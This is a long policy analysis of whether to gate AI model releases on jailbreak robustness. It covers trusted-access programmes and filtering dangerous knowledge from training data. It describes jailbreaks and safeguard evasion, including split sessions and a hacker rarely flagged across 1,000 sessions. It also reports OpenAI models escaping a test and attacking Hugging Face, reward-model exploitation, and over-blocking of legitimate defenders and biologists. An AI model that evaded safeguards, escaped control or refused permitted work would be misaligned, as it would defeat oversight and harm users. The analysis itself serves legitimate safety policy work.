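The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, and FAR.AI jailbroke some leading models for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant.

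But the people who can break strong safeguards may not be the people who would gain most from doing so. The case for mass harm is about the many novices, while the case that even the best-protected models can be jailbroken is mostly about experts. If novices can't break the safeguards and experts don't need the model's help, both premises can be true of different people and the argument fails.

Supporters of a gate reply that an expert can publish or sell a jailbreak, which novices can then use. They add that someone who is very good at breaking chatbots may know nothing about viruses, and so may gain a great deal from a model that can supply that knowledge. A state or a criminal organisation can also employ both kinds of expert.

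Anthropic's cases offer some support for both sides. A weapons cell in Yemen got past some of the safeguards, but not all, by hiding its purpose and splitting its work across sessions. When Claude refused requests from a platform serving virologists, the platform sent them to more permissive models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models. That may mean the strongest safeguards were working, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

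### What withdrawing a model can and cannot undo

A company that hosts its own model can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch. This is the best objection to the premise about irreversible harm, because a developer that can withdraw a model when something goes wrong can release it, watch closely and learn things that no test would have revealed.

Withdrawal stops further help, but attackers keep the help they already got. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, its members had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. Bans also don't always last. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access within days.

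The developer also has to notice the problem in time. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A biological attack would probably leave the developer more time to act. Withdrawal is therefore a good response only to slow misuse that the developer can see.

### Whether holding back prevents more harm than it causes

Amodei defends holding back general releases while classifiers are too weak, and some British officials give a reason to think wide access currently favours attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) that AI progress changes the risk for every organisation.

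Holding a model back also deprives defenders of it. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, and by late September there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Governments also want capable models for biological defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments for this purpose.

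The fictional company's model from earlier would add 0.02 expected catastrophes a year, so a six-month delay would avoid 0.01. If a catastrophe kills a million people, the delay saves 10,000 lives on average. The delay does more harm than good if the public would have gained more than that from six months of access, for example through faster medical research. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of the same help, the delay saves only about 1,000 lives.

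Supporters of a gate can reply that it need only cover general release. Vetted researchers and security teams could use the model in the meantime, which would preserve many of the benefits. This reply is good for large institutions, but a small company or an independent researcher may never get through the vetting. This premise also depends the most on what other developers do, since the AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability.

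### A gate as a reason to invest

A gate might also improve safeguards by making a product launch depend on them. This could matter more than the delay. If the fictional company halved the share of attackers who get through, it would reduce expected catastrophes by another 0.01 a year for as long as it offered the model. That reduction is a benefit of the gate only if the company would not have made the same improvement anyway.

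Anthropic's disclosures about staffing fit this argument. In the month before it launched Fable 5, the company moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It evidently had skilled people it could reassign when a launch was close. The doubling could also mean that the work had half as many people as it needed until the last month. But this is one company's account of one launch, and it doesn't show how much the extra staff achieved or whether a formal gate, fear of bad publicity or something else prompted the move.

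The incentive also depends on the standard. If the standard can't be met, a company gains nothing by spending more on safeguards and may do better to lobby against the rule. If the standard is that red-teamers find no universal jailbreak, the company has a reason to hire weak red-teamers. And a company under pressure to fix one known jailbreak may overcorrect. The classifier that Anthropic trained before restoring Fable 5 blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The forcing argument therefore works best when the standard is demanding but reachable and outsiders do the testing.

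### Robustness as a rehearsal for harder problems

Some researchers see jailbreaks as an early test of whether developers can control AI at all. FAR.AI made a related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning a powerful model (giving it the aims its developers intend) rely on a second AI system to help train or check it. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's answers during training. The main model learns whatever earns a high score, so if the reward model has weaknesses, the main model will tend to learn to exploit them, and may end up fooling the system meant to oversee it.

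FAR.AI did not expect greater capability to solve the robustness problem. Its researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. Training that opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These were subjective guesses from 2023, but anyone who accepts them should hesitate to demand a general solution before release.

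The obvious objection is that stopping malicious users and aligning a model are different tasks. A model that resists every jailbreak could still pursue aims of its own. OpenAI's models did so when they attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had jailbroken them. Good aims also don't prevent a model from being easy to trick. FAR.AI partly concedes the objection, since it worries most about weaknesses in the helper systems and accepts that an aligned but exploitable main model would not necessarily be dangerous. Jailbreaks that bypass a chatbot's trained refusals exploit weaknesses in the main model, not the helper systems.

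The two tasks overlap more closely in classifiers, which a developer can use to watch for dangerous users or for a misbehaving model. In both cases, something intelligent may be trying to get past the classifier. A company that can't build a classifier to withstand people typing prompts has little reason to trust a similar one against a more capable model. Success against users is weaker evidence that a classifier will stop a model, because the model might know far more about the classifier than any user does.

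This is a reason to work on robustness, but it doesn't by itself justify delaying a release. Researchers can rehearse on a model that is already public, and they may learn more from real users' attacks than from private tests. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work if the helper systems remained vulnerable.

### Which standard the argument supports

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't support banning release until no jailbreak exists. The argument is about preventing mass harm, and many jailbreaks unlock nothing that could cause it. Requiring that red-teamers find no universal jailbreak fits the argument better, but it would miss a narrow jailbreak that exposes one critical software flaw, as well as dangerous help the model gives without a jailbreak. Requiring that the safeguards cost at least a set amount to break takes into account what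 attackers can afford, but it would do little once somebody shares the technique.

The argument best supports a limit on residual risk, because its premises are about expected harm and that standard measures it. Red-teaming results and attack prices would then be evidence for the estimate. The limit should be strictest for irreversible harm, so a developer should demand more of its safeguards against biological weapons than of those against most cyberattacks.

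Marginal risk still matters for the last premise, because holding a model back prevents little harm if attackers can get almost the same help elsewhere. A gate based on residual risk is therefore easiest to defend for a model that is clearly more capable than anything else attackers can use.

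## The case against a gate

People oppose deployment gates for different reasons. Some think attackers will get the same help elsewhere, some fear that careful developers will fall behind careless ones, and some work in security or biology and want to use the models. They make five main arguments, and four of them apply even to a gate that tolerates some jailbreaks.

| Argument | Gates it counts against |
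|---|---|
| Nobody can meet the standard, so the gate never opens | A gate that demands perfection, or any other standard out of reach |
| Attackers can get the same help from other models | Every gate except one that already measures marginal risk |
| A developer that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones | Every gate that binds only some developers |
| Waiting and over-blocking harm defenders, scientists and patients | Every gate, and more so the longer it stays shut |
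| A model can do harm before its release, or after someone steals it | Every gate that covers only release |

### A standard nobody can meet

A gate that blocks a model's release until nobody can jailbreak it is a permanent ban if nobody can achieve or prove that. Anthropic made a similar argument when it protested against the suspension of Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, which supports the claim that nobody meets the standard now. The impossibility results give some reason to doubt that anyone could prove they had met it later.

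Applied consistently, the standard would also require developers to withdraw the models already on sale, because testers have jailbroken them. If the gate applied only to new models, the public would keep using older ones, which are less capable but often easier to jailbreak.

The argument works only if a permanent ban is unacceptable, and not everyone agrees that it is. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the company should stop building larger models and campaign for a pause. Habryka's reasons aren't mainly about jailbreaks, but someone with his views wouldn't abandon a gate just because it might never open.

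Even a standard short of solving jailbreaks may be out of reach. Most supporters of a gate could accept such a standard, since their case doesn't require perfection. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's account of the results, reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The requirement also led the company to develop its classifiers. But the safeguards it had planned for more dangerous models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it loosened the policy in February 2026.

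Anthropic's experience suggests that a company will probably abandon a voluntary gate whose conditions it expects never to meet. A law would be harder to abandon, though legislators could also change it under pressure. But the part of the policy that Anthropic could meet worked much as supporters of a gate would hope.

### What attackers can get elsewhere

The marginal-risk argument is that holding back a model prevents little harm, because attackers can get similar help from another model and will use that one instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out an early version of this comparison to assess how much risk open-weight models added to the risk from closed models and older tools such as web search. It found only weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse. Some people now reverse the comparison and ask how much a closed model adds to the risk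 from open ones.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the security writer Tom Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on strengthening computer systems. He expects people will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Open-weight models offer attackers an easy alternative to jailbreaking closed ones. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Its successor, GLM-5.3, has safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of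 the time in simulated tests using simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what other testers have found with open-weight models.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

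The lag is probably longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That summer, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models from most of 2025. The two groups ran different tests on different models, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between summer and October.

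The estimated lag of open models can vary by several months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results may be closer to the real lag. If so, an overall estimate of three months may be too low.

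The marginal-risk argument fails for a model that is clearly ahead, because attackers have no equivalent to use until other models catch up. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities unavailable elsewhere. Holding back such a model delays an attacker who can wait by only a few months, but it gives defenders the same extra time.

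### An excuse every developer can use

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in some companies' safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but a company that uses rivals as the baseline can always point to a less careful one to justify weakening its own safeguards.

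According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises that if it adjusts its safeguards after a rival's release, it will keep them more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that standard with fairly weak ones.

Small additions to risk also accumulate faster when several companies make them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month, for a total of 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk against it, so that such additions don't build up unnoticed.

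The LessWrong post also argues that since there are only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is intolerable, a tenth of it may be too. This reasoning works well for risks that each company adds separately, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but it is weaker for misuse, because an attacker needs only one helpful model. Withholding a tenth model reduces the danger by almost nothing if nine equally capable models will help the attacker, but if those nine reliably refuse, the tenth accounts for nearly all of the danger.

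A company that claims its model poses a low marginal risk should at least have to show it. That would be a real burden, because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

### Six months of waiting

A hypothetical example shows how much the lag matters. Suppose that on 1 January a developer finishes a model with a new ability to attack computer networks. It gives vetted defenders access at once but delays general release until 1 July. Attackers with unrestricted use of such a model would cause 100 additional breaches a month. The developer's safeguards would prevent 80 of those, leaving 20. Once an open-weight equivalent appears, attackers switch to it and cause 100 a month whatever the developer does.

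| | Equivalent arrives on 1 April | Equivalent arrives on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches before it arrives if the developer releases on 1 January | 3 × 20 = 60 | 9 × 20 = 180 |
| Breaches before it arrives if the developer waits until 1 July | 0 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Breaches the wait prevents | 60 | 120 |
| Months of waiting that prevent nothing | 3 | 0 |

If the equivalent arrives in April, waiting helps only in the first three months. From April to June, it just keeps the model from legitimate users. If the equivalent arrives in October, every month of waiting helps. The developer could also use the six months to improve its safeguards. If the improved safeguards stopped 95% of attempted breaches, there would be 15 breaches from July to September instead of 60, and the wait would prevent 165 in total. If the equivalent arrives in April, better safeguards would prevent nothing, because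 attackers could use the equivalent instead.

The vetted defenders have three months to prepare in one case and nine in the other. They would have had the same time if the developer had released the model to everyone in January, but jailbreakers would have been attacking while they worked. Defenders outside the vetted group are worse off under the delay. In the April case, they get the closed model three months after attackers get an equivalent open-weight model, though these defenders can use the open-weight model too.

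Raschka measures the three-month lag from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, so the figure doesn't show whether holding a model back would also delay its open-weight equivalent. If open-weight developers make progress independently, a gate wouldn't slow them, and an equivalent could arrive in April, three months after the model is finished. But if they learn from the public model, for instance by training on its answers, the three months would start in July, and the gate would delay the equivalent until October. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

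Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. According to the online journal Just Security, Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners and 40 more organisations so that they could secure critical software. They found more than 10,000 flaws. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement, and Fasano and colleagues consider it similarly capable of building complete cyberattacks.

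That is substantial evidence that a lag can give defenders useful time, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and attackers can exploit the delay. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and built successful attacks on all six versions tested, for about $1,000 each. The researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Still, if defenders publish fixes faster than they can deliver them, their head start may also give attackers useful information.

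### The developer that stops alone

Companies may release models too early even if they would all be better off if they all waited. Suppose two companies each have a model ready, and we score each company's result. If both wait for better safeguards, each gets 3. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it wins the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a company gains a point by releasing, so both release and get 1 each instead of 3. This is a collective-action problem, and an agreement or law that binds both companies could solve it.

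Opponents of stopping alone also argue that it would leave the public worse off, because careless developers would take the lead if only the careful one stopped. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is one version of this argument. Mowshowitz quotes another from the AI safety researcher known as davidad, who once thought voluntary slowdowns were a good idea because they might have led to an international agreement. By 2026 he no longer thought that plausible, and he favoured racing as the best way to make things go well for most people now alive.

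Critics of this reasoning think it helps cause the race it describes. Mowshowitz expects companies to use their rivals' behaviour as a "basically universal excuse to go forward" whatever the risk. He also worries that when a company with a reputation for caution says cooperation is impossible, others become less willing to make sacrifices. He accepts that it may be right to abandon a promise nobody else has matched, but thinks Anthropic should have made clear from the start that its restraint depended on other companies doing the same.

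The evidence on whether restraint spreads is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023, but *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai might have been expected to show no restraint at all, but Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards, which suggests that the delay achieved little.

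A release gate is also a much smaller sacrifice than a halt to development. The company loses revenue and the chance to learn from ordinary users, but it can keep training and need not lose its technical lead. The argument is therefore much stronger against stopping training than against delaying a release.

A long delay could still be expensive. Free models lag by about three months overall, so a company that waits six may find that they have caught up with the model it is about to sell. A national law would spread that cost over every company it covers, but foreign companies could keep releasing models. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so an American gate wouldn't cover the rival that matters most to the marginal-risk argument.

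### What defenders, scientists and patients lose

Security teams complain that safeguards hinder them more than they hinder attackers. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual AI model refused to help, and switching to GLM-5.2 delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting open-weight models, but Bianco doubts that most organisations could do the same during an attack.

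Z.ai has used this complaint to promote its models. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that an open world also needs "an open shield" and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a related objection to American policy in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe). He writes that attackers gained AI tools nearly as good as the best one, Mythos, just as defenders lost access to it.

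The same safeguards sometimes do little to stop attackers. Uren describes a hacker with modest skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security testing without information about who is asking and why. Both models were from late 2025, and newer classifiers are stricter, so the same hacker might have more trouble today. But stricter classifiers will probably also block more defenders unless the developer can identify them.

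Anthropic deliberately blocked too much in biology when it launched Fable 5. Its classifiers sent almost every biology question, including some about laboratory results or symptoms, to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, and the company accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

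The lost research could include work on valuable medicines. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks work on toxins could easily block a similar project. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much research its restrictions have delayed, so it is hard to weigh those delays against the attacks the restrictions may have prevented.

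Developers can also over-block instead of delaying a release. Anthropic says that holding back Fable 5 until it had much better safeguards would have postponed the general release by weeks or months. Programmers and other users got the model sooner because biologists got a restricted version. A gate on the whole model would not have helped biologists, who would have had no access to Fable 5 during the delay, and it would have made everyone else wait too.

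Supporters of a gate can reply that delaying a drug by a few months does less harm than a pandemic. This is persuasive if the delay makes a pandemic noticeably less likely, but the size of the worst outcome alone can't justify a gate. The reply is also less persuasive in cybersecurity, where defenders lose protection while they wait. Even a moderate standard causes these harms, and they grow with every month a model is held back.

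### Models that do harm without a release

The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence for the last argument, because the OpenAI model responsible was not available to the public. According to Bianco, OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for a test, and the model escaped from the test environment. Even the strictest gate on general release would not have prevented the incident.

A release gate doesn't prevent theft either, and someone who has stolen the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Not every company intends to wait until it is. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who defended Anthropic's revised policy, doesn't think the company should slow down merely because it can't prevent theft.

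A model's weights can be stolen whether or not the company sells access to them, so a gate doesn't create the risk of theft. If the chance of theft were 1% a month, the chance over six months would be about 6%, whether the model was held back or on sale. But if the theft happens while the model is held back, the thief has abilities that most defenders lack. Giving vetted defenders early access reduces this disadvantage but leaves out everyone else.

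Supporters of a gate can accept all of this and ask for additional rules on security and internal use. A release gate may still keep a novice from misusing a model through a jailbreak, even if it doesn't prevent theft of the weights. It would become harmful if a company treated it as sufficient, or if it took staff away from protecting the weights and monitoring models in testing to work on jailbreak defence.

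## Withholding dangerous capabilities from most users or from the model

Developers can try to limit what a jailbreak unlocks, either by reserving a model's dangerous abilities for users they have vetted or by building a model that lacks those abilities. They already restrict access on a large scale, mostly in cybersecurity. Removing abilities has worked in experiments on small models, though much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

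### Project Glasswing and the two-tier release

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were the first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June.

Glasswing began a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access later. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic said at the outset that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. This was in effect a deployment gate. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a 'Safe' Version* (2026) quotes an early June update in which Anthropic wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. About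 a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready when Anthropic wrote the update, but a condition as loose as "sufficient" gave outsiders little to check the decision against.

The public loses very little outside the blocked areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

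But only safeguards separate the two versions, so vetting some users doesn't, on its own, reduce the need for jailbreak robustness.

A two-tier release lets a company block much more on the public version, since professionals can get the blocked abilities another way. The fictional company from earlier has a public model that adds 0.02 expected catastrophes a year. Suppose it also offers an unlocked version to vetted users, and two attackers a year get hold of a vetted account. With the same figures as before for monitoring and for the model's help, these attackers add 2 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.002, raising the total to 0.022. But if stricter blocks on the public version cut the share of attackers who get through from 2% to 0.5%, that version adds only 0.005 and the total falls to 0.007.

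Anthropic reasons similarly about tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and testing a network by breaking into it. It planned to block these tasks on Fable 5 until it could better limit them to "known good actors".

### How trusted access works

Anthropic and OpenAI now run standing programmes that security professionals can apply to. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

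| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | 25 users |
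| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes | Newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and research on flaws | The most specialised model needs separate approval |

To prove their identity, individual applicants show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number and describe their security work. Those seeking Red Team Access also need evidence of skill, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews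 Specialized Access with the US government.

Organisations must also attest to their own security, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. For Red Team Access, they attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and replace API keys (the credentials that let a program use the model) at least every seven days.

Approval loosens some safeguards and leaves others in place. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. No tier changes the biology safeguards, and the company has a separate programme for life scientists. At OpenAI, a Daybreak Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red approval. An administrator also has to enable the access, and users have to switch it on for their requests.

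In return, participants normally give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, as it does for Fable 5. An organisation that already has an exemption can use the programme internally with no data retention, which leaves Anthropic much less to search afterwards.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. A Red Team customer that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security. The person must then verify their identity again.

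Developers can also let people benefit from a model without letting them direct it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans code but returns only certain results, such as a flaw or a suggested fix. This gives a jailbreaker much less opportunity than an open conversation does, though someone could still try to hide instructions in the code the model reads.

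### Stolen accounts, insiders and people left out

A thief who takes over a vetted account doesn't need a jailbreak for anything that account allows. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI addresses this by requiring individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey as well as pass a government ID check. The passkey has to stay on a physical key, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. That should stop someone who has only stolen a password, but not necessarily someone who controls the victim's computer after the victim has logged in.

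The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI had to remove Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it asked them to apply again.

Insiders are a harder problem because they can pass identity checks without lying. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview, which the company considered too dangerous to release, and they didn't need a jailbreak to do it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member's job at a third-party contractor helped the group get in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

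Anthropic's current user limits and background checks reduce the number of potential insiders, but on its Team plan a Defense Access approval covers every user in the organisation. A malicious employee could do much of the preparation for an attack as permitted work and would need a jailbreak only for the prohibited parts. Vetting leaves far fewer people in a position to attack the safeguards, but the safeguards still matter, especially if the employer is exempt from data retention. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

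Vetting also leaves out people who would have used the model well. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power, helping decide which defenders get the best tools.

Unaffiliated researchers are better off than they were in April. Individuals can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software. But developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Admitting more of the people who are still excluded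 would make the system fairer and more useful to defenders, but it would create more accounts that could be stolen and more insiders to monitor.

Identity checks for everyone would be a much larger undertaking. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it had to suspend both for all users.

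### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model has never learned how to do something harmful, a jailbreak can't simply reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge about biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

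The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

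*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, so the financial barrier is low. The attacker would also need suitable text to train on, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create.

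Fine-tuning is mainly a threat to open-weight models. Users of a closed model can usually only prompt it, but they can include the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The researchers argue that someone who can find the passage gains little from having a model repeat it. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when a capable model could combine dozens of papers and plan an experiment from them. The researchers also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users.

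Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to keep the rest of biology. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned medicine only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

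This trend may not continue to the size of Mythos 5. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that larger models may learn a dangerous skill from the few hazardous documents a filter misses. A stricter filter would miss fewer of them but discard more harmless documents. They point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

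Filtering has also proved fragile in specialised biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the loss was clear in only one virus family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing.

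### One model with removable parts

A company that filters dangerous material out of its training data also withholds the resulting capabilities from its vetted users. It could train separate models for different groups, but that would multiply the cost of training. Shilov and colleagues instead steer what a model learns from sensitive text into a reserved part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

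*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only some of the time. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users. One training run produced five versions of a model with 800 million parameters, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Each version performed about as well as a model trained separately on filtered data.

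The modules also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, a filtered model still knew the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. That is still a lot, but much of what such small models learn about any subject is general language, and the separation improved as models grew to 5 billion parameters.

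This design would fix the main weakness of the Fable and Mythos arrangement, because the public version would lack the dangerous module, leaving a jailbreaker much less to unlock. Roland and colleagues haven't tested it at the scale of leading models, and they don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Why unlearning is less dependable

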